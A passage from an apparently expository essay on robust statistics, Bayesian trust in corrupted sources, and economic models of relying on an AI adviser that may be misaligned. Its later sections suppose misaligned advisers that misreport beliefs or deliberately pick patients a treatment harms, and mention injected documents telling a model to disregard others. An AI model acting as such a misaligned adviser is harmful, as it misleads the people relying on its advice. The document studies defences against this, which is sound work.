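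Huber proposed an estimator between the two. It works like a mean, except that any observation further than a cutoff k from the estimate counts as exactly k away. With a cutoff of 1 in the town example, the page that gives 1,000 counts as 1 above the estimate, and the estimate comes to 10.16. When all ten pages are honest, no value reaches the cutoff and the estimate equals the mean.

Loh's formulas give the following figures for normal data with a standard deviation of 1.

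| Estimator | Efficiency on clean data | Largest influence of a point | Worst bias at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 64% | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| Huber, k = 1 | 90% | 1.46 | 0.16 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 95% | 1.64 | 0.18 |
| Huber, k = 2 | 99% | 2.10 | 0.23 |
| Mean | 100% | Unlimited | Unlimited |

This is the statistical form of the tradeoff, with efficiency corresponding to consistency, the worst bias to robustness, and the cutoff k to the trust parameter. Part of the frontier is proven. For a given limit on influence, Huber's estimator has the smallest variance on clean data within a broad class of estimators. The tradeoff is also far more favourable than a straight line. Going from the mean to a cutoff of 2 lowers efficiency by 1% and reduces the worst bias from unlimited to 0.23. A statistician can make up the lost efficiency by collecting more data, about 5% more at a cutoff of 1.345.

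As with λ in ski rental, the best cutoff k depends on something unknown in advance, in this case how much of the data is contaminated. To minimise the worst-case variance under symmetric contamination, the best k is 1.345 when about 6% of the data is contaminated and 1 when about 14% is.

Real data may contain enough errors to cancel the mean's advantage over the median. *Robust Estimation*, a survey from 1973, considers normal data in which a tenth of the observations have three times the usual spread. These errors are neither attacks nor especially large, but they reduce the mean's efficiency to about 70%, which is enough to remove its advantage.

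### Many numbers at once

These results are for estimating a single number, but modern applications often estimate thousands together. Taking the median of each coordinate separately leaves an error of order ε√d in d dimensions, which for 10,000 coordinates is 100 times the error for one. Loh's 2023 slides describe a generalisation, the Tukey median, whose error is only of order ε + √(d/n). It is the deepest point in the data, meaning that every flat cut through it leaves many observations on both sides. But finding it takes a number of steps that grows like n to the power d − 1, which is impractical beyond a few dimensions.

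A practical alternative is to find the direction in which the data spread out most, discard the outliers along it, and repeat. For contaminated normal data, this filtering method has an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)) and needs roughly d log d observations. At 10% contamination, the extra factor √(log(1/ε)) is about 1.5, so this efficient method comes close to the limit.

### A bound for rules that follow or ignore

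A similar argument limits any rule that either follows a context or ignores it. Let h(x) be the probability that a helpful context is x, let m(x) be the probability that a harmful one is x, and suppose the rule follows x with probability r(x). The share of helpful contexts it follows, A, is the sum of r(x)h(x) over all x. The share of harmful ones, B, is the sum of r(x)m(x), so A − B is the sum of r(x)(h(x) − m(x)).

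Because r(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the rule follows the advice in every context where h(x) exceeds m(x) and ignores it in the rest. That maximum is the total variation distance d between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. So A − B ≤ d for every such rule, however much computing power it uses.

In the opening example, the model scores 70 + 25A with correct documents and 70 − 50B with misleading ones. If d is 0.6, a model that keeps 90% of the benefit follows at least 30% of the harmful documents, so its robustness is at most 55%. If d is 0, A equals B and every possible pair of scores lies on the straight line. The check added to that example gives A = 0.9 and B = 0.2, which is possible only if the distance d is at least 0.7.

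The bound is not always attainable. Suppose 90% of helpful documents and 30% of harmful ones have working citations, and the two kinds look the same in every other respect. The distance is 0.6, and a model that follows only the documents with working citations attains the bound. But to get all of the benefit, a model must follow every document and accept all of the harm, although the inequality alone would allow it to follow only 40% of the harmful ones. In general, the best rule is to follow contexts with a high likelihood ratio h(x)/m(x). Robust tests clip this ratio so that no single observation determines the result.

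Testing a detector gives only a lower bound on the distance, because a better detector may exist. An attacker also chooses m(x) and can reduce the distance by imitating helpful documents more closely.

The bound need not hold for models with more options. A model could use a document's figures but disregard its recommendation, or decline to answer. It could also look for confirmation elsewhere, which adds evidence and can increase the distance between the genuine and corrupted cases. Sometimes the same action is right in both cases. If an invoice gives new bank details, phoning the supplier on a known number is sensible whether the invoice is genuine or forged. The model still cannot tell which it has received, but it no longer loses a payment by guessing wrong.

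### Classifiers trained on corrupted examples

Researchers have recently found exact limits for learning a yes-or-no rule from labelled examples when an adversary can replace a fraction ε of them. Suppose ε is 5%, 10% of examples concern one question, and two candidate rules differ only on that question. By changing half of the labels on that question, the adversary can make yes and no equally common, whichever rule is true. A classifier that commits to one answer is then wrong on 10% of cases (2ε) if the other rule is true, while one that picks yes or no at random for that question is wrong on 5% (ε) under either rule.

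*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that randomised classifiers can achieve an error of about ε if the learner knows how clean inputs are distributed. Without that knowledge, the best achievable error is 1.5ε. A moderate sample of uncorrupted, unlabelled inputs is enough, so a trustworthy set of questions without answers removes a third of the worst-case error. Randomness matters only when single inputs make up a large share of the data, as the frequent question does. Otherwise, the randomised classifier can be converted into a fixed one with nearly the same error.

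Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* that choosing the rule that best fits the corrupted data can give an error of 2ε. The true rule disagrees with at most a fraction ε of the data, so the best-fitting rule does too. But all of those disagreements may fall on clean examples, and the rule may also be wrong on the clean examples that the adversary removed.

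Blanc's method instead computes, for each candidate rule, how much corruption the adversary would have needed to produce the observed data if that rule were true. It then finds a classifier whose error against each candidate is at most about that amount. When the adversary corrupts little, the error against the true rule is small, so with enough data the protection does not reduce accuracy. Blanc's version for known input distributions was too slow to use. Klivans and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves the same error, provided it can call a procedure that finds the best-fitting rule for any dataset.

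Knowing which part of the data is clean can help even more in regression, which estimates how a response depends on its inputs. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an adversary can falsify both inputs and responses, an error proportional to ε remains however large the sample, but if it can falsify only responses, the error can shrink to zero. This is possible because an estimator can concentrate on observations with large inputs, where a false response changes the estimated slope least. However, squaring the amount of data reduces this error by only about 30%. The paper also gives strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the improvement when there are many inputs.

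### When most of the data is corrupt

When half the data is corrupt, an adversary can make that half look like the real data shifted by a large amount, and nobody can tell which half is real. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that a learner can still produce a short list of candidate answers with a guarantee that at least one is approximately right. This approach is called list-decodable learning.

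Suppose only a quarter of the observations are real. Bad observations that resemble the real ones can shift an estimate only a little. Those that differ greatly form their own clusters, and at most about four clusters can each contain a quarter of the data. A short list of candidate estimates can therefore include a good one. More generally, if the real share is α, the list's length need only be a modest power of 1/α. For the mean of data with standard deviation at most σ in every direction, the best candidate has an error of about σ/√α, apart from logarithmic factors.

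A learner can then use a little trusted data to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues estimate that choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m verified observations, so squaring the length of the list only doubles the number needed. Conversely, if three verified observations would be enough to learn the answer and a quarter of the data is real, a learner with no verified observations can produce a list by drawing random triples from the untrusted data and computing an answer from each. On average, one triple in 64 is entirely real, so a list from a few hundred triples almost certainly includes a good answer.

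A longer list can also be more accurate. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) consider normal data and require the list to include a candidate within distance τ of the true mean. The shortest possible list has length exp(C log²(1/α)/τ²), where C is bounded above and below by constants, so halving τ quadruples the exponent. Neither this length nor the number of verified observations needed to choose from the list depends on the dimension. However, the method needs a great deal of untrusted data, and its running time becomes enormous as α and τ shrink.

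If the corruption does not depend on the data, a learner can recover a single answer even when most values are wrong. In *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025) study linear equations in d unknowns. Each right-hand side is exactly correct with probability α, and the errors in the rest are independent of the coefficients. About d/α equations are enough to find the exact solution, because the true values satisfy far more equations than any false ones. The best known efficient algorithms need about d/α², which is ten times as many when a tenth of the equations are correct. An adversary who chose the errors after seeing the equations could make a false solution satisfy most of them.

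### How well context fits the model

Several documents about the same question resemble a statistical sample if their authors worked independently and an attacker controls only a minority of them. If each gives a number, the median of ten tolerates four bad ones. But ε here is the share of bad documents in the model's context, and a search engine can make that much larger than their share of the web. An attacker who writes six pages aimed at one query may take six of the top ten results, which makes ε 0.6.

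A model that reads ten documents together has no built-in limit on how much each one can influence its answer. One document may contain an instruction to disregard the other nine, whereas a value in a list cannot change how the median is computed. Reading each document separately and voting on the answers can restore this limit.

With a single document there is no majority to rely on, and the total variation bound applies to a model that can only follow or ignore it. More documents help only if they are independent. Suppose a website's documents are either all helpful or all harmful, and each has working citations with probability 90% if helpful or 30% if harmful, independently of the others. The total variation distance between the citation results of the two kinds of site is 0.6 for one document, 0.76 for three and 0.89 for five, but it stays at 0.6 for five copies of the same document.

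## Bayesian updating when the source may be corrupted

A Bayesian reasoner assigns a probability to each way a source might behave and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each report multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of receiving that report if the claim is true divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. If the assigned probabilities are right, every report gets the right weight and no other method does better on average, which might seem to remove the tradeoff between consistency and robustness.

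### One report from a doubtful source

If an honest source is right 99% of the time, hearing "true" from it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.99/0.01 = 99. Suppose instead that the source is corrupted with probability ε and honest otherwise, which is Huber's contamination model applied to a single source. The probability of a report is then a mixture likelihood, equal to (1 − ε) times its probability if the source is honest plus ε times its probability if the source is corrupted.

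Consider a source that is right 99% of the time when uncorrupted, but has a probability ε = 0.1 of being corrupted, in which case it always says "true". The probability of hearing "true" is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 = 0.991 if the claim is true and 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109 if it is false. The possibility of corruption therefore reduces the likelihood ratio from 99 to about 9.

Making the honest source more accurate barely helps. Even if it never made a mistake, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 9 to 1/0.1 = 10. The ratio cannot exceed 1/ε, because a false claim is still reported as "true" with probability at least ε, and a true claim with probability at most 1. Halving ε to 0.05 helps more, raising the ratio from 9 to nearly 17.

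The factor also depends on what a corrupted source does. The figures below are for ε = 0.1.

| Behaviour of a corrupted source | Factor after "true" | Factor after "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 16 | 1/16 |
| Always says "true" | 9.1 | 1/99 |
| Always says the opposite of the truth | 8.2 | 1/8.2 |

If corrupted sources always say "true", a "false" answer can only come from an honest source, so it keeps its full weight. An adversary can exploit listeners who assume this by saying "false" about true claims. The listeners will then divide the odds by 99, when the evidence justifies dividing them by only 9.

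Because of the cap, many weak pieces of evidence can also outweigh one strong piece that would otherwise equal them. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, compares a single item that multiplies the odds by ten billion with ten independent items that multiply them by 10 each. If the evidence is certainly genuine, the two are equivalent. If each item has a 1% chance of coming from a witness who would say the same thing regardless of the truth, the strong item multiplies the odds by at most 100. Each weak item still multiplies them by 9.1, and all ten together multiply them by nearly four billion.

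### Copies and shared failures

That calculation requires the weak items to fail independently. Suppose a language model retrieves five web pages that all support a claim, but all five copied the same source. They count as one report, so the factor is still about 9. Treating them as independent would give 9.1 to the fifth power, or about 62,000. If the claim's prior probability is one in 1,000, this mistake would raise the model's final estimate from just under 1% to 98%.

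Five separate answers from one source are hardly better evidence than five copies of one answer if corruption affects all of them together. In the example, five answers of "true" raise the factor only to 9.6, because the cap of 10 applies to the source, not to each answer.

If a line-up may be biased, additional witnesses who agree can weaken the case against a suspect. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses police line-ups in which, when properly run, 52% of witnesses pick out a guilty suspect and 13% pick out an innocent one. In a biased line-up, such as one where only the suspect matches the description, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt when all witnesses pick the suspect peaks at about 94% with three witnesses and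 falls to 59% with ten.

The probability of guilt falls because ten witnesses would all identify a guilty suspect in only 0.14% of fair line-ups, compared with 35% of biased ones. Unanimity is therefore strong evidence of bias. With the same figures, six identifications out of ten would put the probability of guilt above 99%, since a biased line-up would rarely produce four dissenters. Gunn and colleagues connect this to an ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted any defendant its judges unanimously condemned.

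### Clipping the evidence

All these calculations need a description of how a corrupted source behaves. *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) gives a method for cases without one. The classical test between two hypotheses multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations and compares the product with a threshold, so a single ratio that is very large or close to zero can outweigh all the others.

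Suppose a sensor's readings centre on 0 when a machine is working and on 1 when it is faulty, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Nine readings of 0 favour a working machine by 90 to 1. If the tenth reading is 10, it favours a fault by about 13,000 to 1, so the ten readings together favour a fault by 148 to 1. But a reading of 10 is extremely improbable under either hypothesis, and a broken sensor would explain it better.

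Huber's remedy is to clip each ratio at a lower and an upper limit before multiplying. If up to 10% of the readings may be corrupt, the limits in this example are about 0.54 and 1.87. The nine ordinary readings keep their full weight, the tenth reading's ratio is reduced to 1.87, and the evidence favours a working machine by 48 to 1.

Huber found the limits by constructing the most damaging corruption. An adversary does the most harm by placing the corrupt readings where they suggest a fault when the machine is working, and where they suggest normal operation when it is faulty. This gives two distributions, called the least favourable pair, whose likelihood ratio is the original ratio clipped at both ends.

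The clipped test makes at least as many errors against the least favourable pair as against any other permitted corruption, so that pair is its worst case. The clipped test is also a likelihood ratio test for that pair, and a likelihood ratio test gives the best possible balance between the two kinds of error when both distributions are fully specified. No other test can do better against that pair, so no other test has a better worst case. For the single source with ε = 0.1, the same method clips the factor of 99 to 8.2, which is the factor if the source always says the opposite of the truth when corrupted.

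Huber's test balances false alarms against missed detections, but it doesn't let the user fix the false alarm rate in advance. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) adds this ability by turning the clipped ratios into a running score. The score starts at 1 and, if there is no fault, does not rise on average under any permitted corruption. A user can therefore watch it continuously and raise the alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The guarantee holds even if the adversary adapts each corruption to the earlier data. As ε shrinks to zero, evidence of a real fault accumulates as fast as in the best test without protection against corruption.

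Clipping fails once the adversary can make the data look the same under both hypotheses. Saha and Ramdas note that this happens when the corruption can shift each distribution by half the total variation distance between them. Clipping also discards information. Huber observed that a discordant minority of observations might be the best clue to improving the model. For example, one discordant sensor reading may be the only sign that the sensor needs replacing.

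### Letting a conflicting source go

The shape of the assumed error distribution determines how a reasoner combines conflicting numerical estimates. Suppose two sources estimate the same quantity at 0 and 10. If the reasoner models both errors as bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the combined estimate is 5, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Neither source supports a value near 5, yet the reasoner is as confident as if they had agreed.

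A heavy-tailed distribution allows for occasional large errors. An error of ten units is about 100 times less likely than no error under the Cauchy distribution, but more than 10²¹ times less likely under the bell curve. If the reasoner uses a Cauchy distribution for the second source and a bell curve for the first, the combined estimate moves from the first source's value toward the second's by about 0.7 when they disagree by 3, 0.2 when they disagree by 10, and 0.02 when they disagree by 100. The second source influences the estimate when it is roughly compatible with the first and has almost no effect when it is far away. Bayes' rule produces this result without a cutoff, because a large error is more probable under the second source's distribution than under the first's.

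In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi review proofs that a growing conflict between sources leads to complete rejection of one of them. The proofs cover cases from a single observation up to models with many parameters, but they caution that even these are far simpler than the models in routine use.

The rejected source can also be the reasoner's own prior belief. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi recommend heavy-tailed priors for clinical trials, where results from earlier patients may not apply to the current ones. With a heavy-tailed prior, Bayes' rule automatically discards the old results if they conflict with the new data. Light-tailed priors, which they call "dogmatic", keep pulling the estimate towards the old results.

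The modeller still decides which source is discounted. Assigning the Cauchy distribution to the first source instead of the second would change the estimate from 0.2 to 9.8. If both sources have Cauchy errors, the posterior has two equal peaks, one near each source's estimate, and choosing between them requires further evidence.

A neural network can learn this behaviour from examples. In *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024) trained networks on simulated datasets to estimate the parameters that had generated them. When they mixed values from a Cauchy distribution into the training data, the trained network tolerated a much larger share of outliers, and those outliers had only a limited effect on it. As with the median, they measured a loss of efficiency on clean data. The network's designer still has to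 choose a corruption model, because the training data must include some form of corruption.

### Learning how reliable a source is

So far ε has been fixed, but a report can also change the listener's opinion of its source. Anyone who reads an acquaintance's post linking vaccines to autism is likely to think less of the acquaintance. Philosophers model this by having the listener update belief in the claim and trust in the source together.

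In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's 2003 model, a source is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or a randomiser that affirms the claim with probability a whether or not the claim is true. If the claim has prior probability h, the source affirms it with probability hr + (1 − r)a. After an affirmation, the claim is true with probability h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a), and the source is reliable with probability hr / (hr + (1 − r)a).

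If a source with r = 0.9 and a = 0.5 affirms a claim with a prior probability of 1%, a single application of Bayes' rule raises the claim's probability to 16% and lowers trust in the source from 90% to 15%. People seem to reason in a similar way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for the Bovens–Hartmann model in an experiment on how participants revise their trust in sources that report something unlikely.

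The model cannot represent a consistent liar, because its unreliable sources only guess. Erik Olsson's 2011 model allows every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, tested both models in simulations where an agent received ten reports from one source. Agents that began with a trust of about two thirds and revised it after each report were hardly more accurate than an agent that kept its trust at that level.

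In Olsson's model, no agent could recognise a liar if it started without an opinion on the claim. The agents trusted the source at first, so the first lie moved them towards a false belief. Each later lie agreed with that belief and so increased their trust. Telling the agents how often such claims are true helped them detect liars in some cases, but many errors remained.

Merdes and colleagues also found a dilemma in how to process a series of reports. An agent that updates after each report and keeps only its current belief and trust loses the link between the two, so its conclusion depends on the order of the reports. An agent that reconsiders all the reports together avoids this, but its conclusion about the claim depends on its initial trust, however many reports it receives. Initial trust has the same lasting effect in the earlier example, where it sets the cap of 1/ε.

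### When the surprising report is true

Critics of this approach object that a listener who judges sources by their fit with existing beliefs will reject true surprises and lose trust in the people who report them. If the beliefs are wrong, the listener discounts the evidence that could correct them. Simulations by Merdes and colleagues support the objection. Agents that revised their trust virtually ignored the reports when they knew that a claim of a certain kind was almost always true or almost always false. In these cases, Olsson's model did worse than the agent with fixed trust when sources were highly reliable.

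*Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the physicist E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability, examines a reported telepathy experiment in which Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, when chance would give about 7,420. The results favour telepathy over pure chance by a factor of about 10¹³⁶. Jaynes was not persuaded, because error, trickery or selective reporting could produce the same figures just as easily. If those explanations are together more probable than telepathy at the outset, they remain more probable after the report. More extreme results would not change this, because they would only shift probability from chance to deception.

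Jaynes accepted that this reasoning can lead to false conclusions. In the eighteenth century, educated people dismissed true reports of stones falling from the sky. People also disbelieved Jaynes and a colleague when they announced a method that improved the resolution of certain measurements by orders of magnitude. He thought a claim of a 50% improvement would have convinced people at once.

One reply is that disbelief can be the right policy even when it is sometimes wrong. If false reports of marvels far outnumber true ones, a listener who believed them all would be wrong much more often than one who disbelieved them all. This defends the policy on average, but it doesn't help someone whose surprising report is true.

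In the Bovens–Hartmann example, if a second, equally reliable source independently makes the same claim, the probability of the claim rises from 16% to 78%, and trust in the first source rises from 15% to 74%. This reversal requires the listener to remember the first report and hear from the second source.

Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss how such agreement between independent witnesses can be more convincing when their report is less plausible. Suppose each witness has a 50% chance of knowing the culprit and otherwise names a suspect at random. With two equally likely suspects, one witness raises the probability that the named person is guilty to 75%, and two who agree raise it to 90%. With 1,000 suspects, one witness raises it to only about 50%, but two who agree raise it to 99.9%, because two guesses would almost never coincide. The effect depends entirely on the witnesses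 being independent.

A listener can also judge a source by how often its claims prove correct, instead of by how well they fit the listener's beliefs. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares these two strategies. Manufacturers establish the accuracy of a pregnancy test by comparing its results with actual pregnancies, so a user has no reason to distrust the test merely because its answer is unexpected. Jaynes won over his doubters similarly, by giving them free software to test the method on their own data.

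Checking a source works only if someone eventually learns the right answer. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither philosophical model can estimate a source's reliability well without a record of its past successes and failures. Even that record can mislead, because a strategic source can answer truthfully when a check is likely and lie otherwise.

### When the corruption model is a guess

Once someone specifies how often corruption occurs and what a corrupted source does, Bayes' rule determines the best response. If the specification is a guess, that guess acts as a trust parameter. For example, a source that is either right or deliberately wrong might report on a claim with a prior probability of 50%. A reasoner who assumes the source is wrong with probability e gives the claim a probability of 1 − e after the source says it is true. The squared error of that probability is e² if the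 source was right and (1 − e)² if it was wrong.

| Assumed chance of a wrong report (e) | Error if the report is right | Error if the report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 (report ignored) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If we know that 10% of reports are wrong, setting e, the assumed fraction of wrong reports, to 10% gives the lowest average error, 0.09. If we don't know the fraction, a smaller e improves consistency but worsens robustness. Only ignoring the report guarantees an error no higher than the baseline of 0.25.

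A Bayesian who is unsure of the rate can put a probability distribution on it. For a single report, only the average of that distribution matters, so this amounts to choosing another value of e. An adversary who knows the choice can lie more often than the reasoner assumed.

A reliable upper limit on corruption restores a useful guarantee. If at most 10% of reports can be wrong, a reasoner who assumes 10% has an average error of at most 0.09, whatever the adversary does within that limit. Huber's test relies on a similar limit. A language model reading web pages rarely has such a limit. Even if it uses context much as a Bayesian would, its assumptions about corruption come from its training data, and hostile text may be far more common in the pages it later retrieves than in that data.

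## Models of an adviser who may be misaligned

A decision maker who doesn't know how a corrupted source behaves can plan for the worst it could do. Economists have recently applied this approach to AI advisers, which may share a user's goals or work against them when the user cannot tell which. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) solves the problem for a decision maker who knows the probability α that the adviser is aligned but nothing about what a misaligned adviser does.

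### The trust region

In this model, the world is in one of N possible states. The adviser has evidence about the state and holds a belief, which is a probability for each state. With probability α it reports this belief truthfully, and otherwise it can report anything. The decision maker, who may also have private information, chooses a rule for turning reports into actions and scores the rule by

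α × (expected payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff a misaligned adviser could cause).

The first payoff is consistency and the second is robustness, so the best rule is a point on the frontier, and α determines which point. The objective reflects the fact that the user cannot rule out any output. Dworczak and Smolin stress that it doesn't require believing that a misaligned AI is malicious.

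They prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to a trust region, a connected set of beliefs that the decision maker accepts. If the report falls inside the region, the decision maker takes it at face value and combines it with any private information by Bayes' rule. If it falls outside, the decision maker replaces it with the closest belief in the region and acts on that. Distance is measured by the payoff lost by acting on one belief when the other is correct, called the Bregman distance. This replacement resembles Huber's clipping of likelihood ratios, except that the limits depend on the decision as well as on the risk of corruption.

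Clipping is optimal because a misaligned adviser does the most damage by inducing the accepted belief furthest from its own, which always lies on the edge of the region of accepted beliefs. Reports from the interior therefore come only from truthful advisers, and the decision maker loses nothing by believing them. A wider region lets a truthful adviser convey more but also lets a misaligned one induce more extreme beliefs.

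### Two states worked in full

Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false. The decision maker must give a probability that it is true, and the loss is the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false). The adviser's belief is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. By symmetry, the trust region runs from some m to 1 − m.

A misaligned adviser who thinks the statement is probably true reports a value of m or less, and one who thinks it is probably false reports 1 − m or more. Low reports can therefore come from either kind of adviser. A truthful adviser sends one with probability αm, and its average belief is then m/2. A misaligned adviser sends one with probability (1 − α)/2, and its average belief is then 3/4. The edge is in the right place if the average belief behind all low reports is m itself:

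(αm × m/2 + (1 − α)/2 × 3/4) / (αm + (1 − α)/2) = m

Multiplying out gives 4αm² + 4(1 − α)m − 3(1 − α) = 0. For α = 0.9, this is 3.6m² + 0.4m − 0.3 = 0, so m is about 0.24. The decision maker accepts a report of 0.6 but treats 0.05 as 0.24 and 0.97 as 0.76.

The table gives the expected squared error for several values of α. Ignoring the adviser gives an error of 0.250. Fully trusting a truthful adviser reduces it to 0.167 rather than zero, because even that adviser is usually uncertain.

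| α | Trust region | Error if truthful | Error if misaligned | Average error | Average error with full trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 only | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.458 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.227 | 0.278 | 0.247 | 0.400 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.198 | 0.339 | 0.233 | 0.313 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.176 | 0.449 | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.167 | 0.634 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

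Fully trusting the adviser is better than having no advice only when α exceeds about 86%, while using the trust region is better whenever α exceeds 50%. The region widens slowly as α approaches 1. The probability of misalignment has to fall by about a factor of four to halve m.

### Why the rule needs no commitment

Dworczak and Smolin show that a decision maker who plans to clip extreme reports need not be tempted to believe one when it arrives. The misaligned adviser has a worst-case strategy that makes clipping the correct use of Bayes' rule after every report. They prove this for any problem with finitely many adviser beliefs and types of private information, and separately for the two-state case.

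In the example with α = 0.9, the misaligned adviser can spread its low reports so that it sends 32% of all reports of 0 and 7% of all reports of 0.2. The statement is then true 24% of the time after either report, so the best estimate is 0.24. The guarantee is as good as if the decision maker had known the misaligned adviser's strategy in advance. An analyst can therefore show that a proposed rule is optimal by finding a worst-case strategy that makes the rule a best response to every report.

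The same region solves the medical example in *Robust Trust*. A doctor decides whether to order further tests, using a patient interview and an AI's reading of an X-ray. At α = 0.9, the doctor never takes the AI's reading to mean more than a 76% chance of disease, so the doctor's own evidence can always outweigh it. Dworczak and Smolin compare this with how hospitals use imaging AI, mostly as a second reader or to decide which scans a radiologist should look at first.

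### How much alignment makes advice worth having

Dworczak and Smolin use the term "minimal viable alignment" for the probability of alignment above which advice can help. This threshold depends on the adviser's information and always lies between 1/N and 1/2. If the adviser has any information and more information would always improve the decision, an alignment probability above 1/2 is enough for advice to help.

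With two states, the threshold is exactly 1/2. Suppose the adviser knows whether the statement is true. If α is 1/2 and the misaligned adviser always says the opposite of the truth, the decision maker hears "true" equally often whether the statement is true or false, so the report contains no information. If α is lower, the misaligned adviser can produce the same result by sometimes telling the truth.

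When there are more possible states, it can be harder for a misaligned adviser to make the advice worthless. Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects has hidden a stolen painting, and the police can search one house. An aligned adviser names the thief. If the adviser is aligned with probability α, searching the named suspect's house succeeds with probability at least α, whatever a misaligned adviser would do. A random search succeeds with probability 1/10, so the advice has value whenever α is above 10%. At exactly 10%, a misaligned adviser can make it worthless by naming each of the nine innocent suspects equally often.

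This low threshold depends on the truth having no single opposite for the misaligned adviser to report. In another example in *Robust Trust*, the adviser's beliefs are spread evenly in every direction around a central point, so each belief has a mirror image on the other side. The misaligned adviser induces a belief in that opposite direction, and the threshold is again 1/2 however many states there are. Having many possible answers is therefore not enough to make an unreliable adviser useful.

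### All or nothing with two actions

If the decision maker has only two actions and no private information, partial trust is almost never optimal. Let G be the gain from taking an action in the cases where it helps, and L the loss from taking it in the cases where it hurts, both averaged over all cases. The decision maker should trust every report if α exceeds max(L, G)/(L + G) and ignore every report otherwise.

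Suppose a lender gains 1 from each borrower who repays and loses 10 from each who defaults, and 80% of applicants would repay. Without advice, the lender rejects everyone and earns nothing. An aligned adviser who knows which applicants would repay earns the lender G = 0.8 per applicant, and a misaligned one costs it L = 2. Following the advice is profitable if 0.8α exceeds 2(1 − α), which requires α above 71%.

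The lender's rule amounts to two probabilities, those of lending after the most favourable report and after the least favourable one. Expected profit is linear in both, so some extreme choice is always optimal. For the same reason, no intermediate p beats both extremes in the opening example when the share of misleading documents is known. The threshold is never below 1/2, and it rises towards 1 as the possible loss grows. If L is 99 times G, the adviser must be aligned more than 99% of the time. (A similar comparison of costs decides whether to filter text that may contain a prompt injection.)

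Partial trust becomes useful again when the decision maker has more options or more information. A lender who can offer a smaller loan, or who has interviewed the applicant, can give some weight to a favourable report without relying on it entirely.

### Limiting what the AI can see and do

In *Robust Trust*, the decision maker controls only the response to the advice. In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), a designer lets the AI choose individual cases but restricts its choices in advance. The paper's example is a treatment worth +1 to a patient it helps and −1 to a patient it harms. The designer knows only the success rate in each group of patients, such as an age group, while an AI with more data might know which patients within the group would benefit.

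The designer has two controls. The first is a treatment rate, which sets how many patients in each group receive the treatment but lets the AI choose them. The second is a restriction on the AI's inputs, which limits how well the AI can distinguish patients who would benefit from those who would not. For each design, Fudenberg and Liang calculate a best case, in which the AI is aligned and the inputs turn out as useful as they could be, and a worst case, in which the AI is misaligned and the inputs help it do harm.

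If the treatment would help 4/9 of patients in a group, treating everyone would do more harm than good, so without the AI the designer treats no one and the payoff is 0. If the AI gets unrestricted inputs and must treat 4/9 of the group, an aligned AI picks exactly the patients the treatment helps, for a payoff of 4/9, while a misaligned AI picks only patients the treatment harms, for −4/9.

Fudenberg and Liang prove that this equal exchange holds in general. With unrestricted inputs, the frontier of best and worst cases is a straight line with slope −1, so improving the best case by one unit worsens the worst case by one unit. Changing the treatment rate only moves the designer along this line. A designer who gives more than half the weight to the worst case does best by excluding the AI from every group.

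Restricting the AI's inputs can improve the tradeoff. Suppose the designer can guarantee that the inputs never single out patients whose chance of benefiting is below some floor, though they may identify patients who are certain to benefit. A misaligned AI then cannot find the patients whom the treatment would certainly harm. The results for the group with a success rate of 4/9 are below.

| Floor on the chance of benefit | Share treated | Best case | Worst case | Possible gain per unit of possible loss |
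|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0.444 | −0.444 | 1 |
| 1/5 | 31% | 0.306 | −0.183 | 1.7 |
| 1/3 | 17% | 0.167 | −0.056 | 3 |
| 2/5 | 7% | 0.074 | −0.015 | 5 |

A floor of 1/3 is the best choice for a designer who puts 5/8 of the weight on the worst case. It gives a weighted payoff of 1/36, compared with −1/9 for unrestricted inputs. In groups where most patients benefit, the optimal restriction reverses. It allows the inputs to identify patients who would certainly be harmed, but not patients who are nearly certain to benefit, because a misaligned AI would deny treatment to patients it could identify as nearly certain to benefit.

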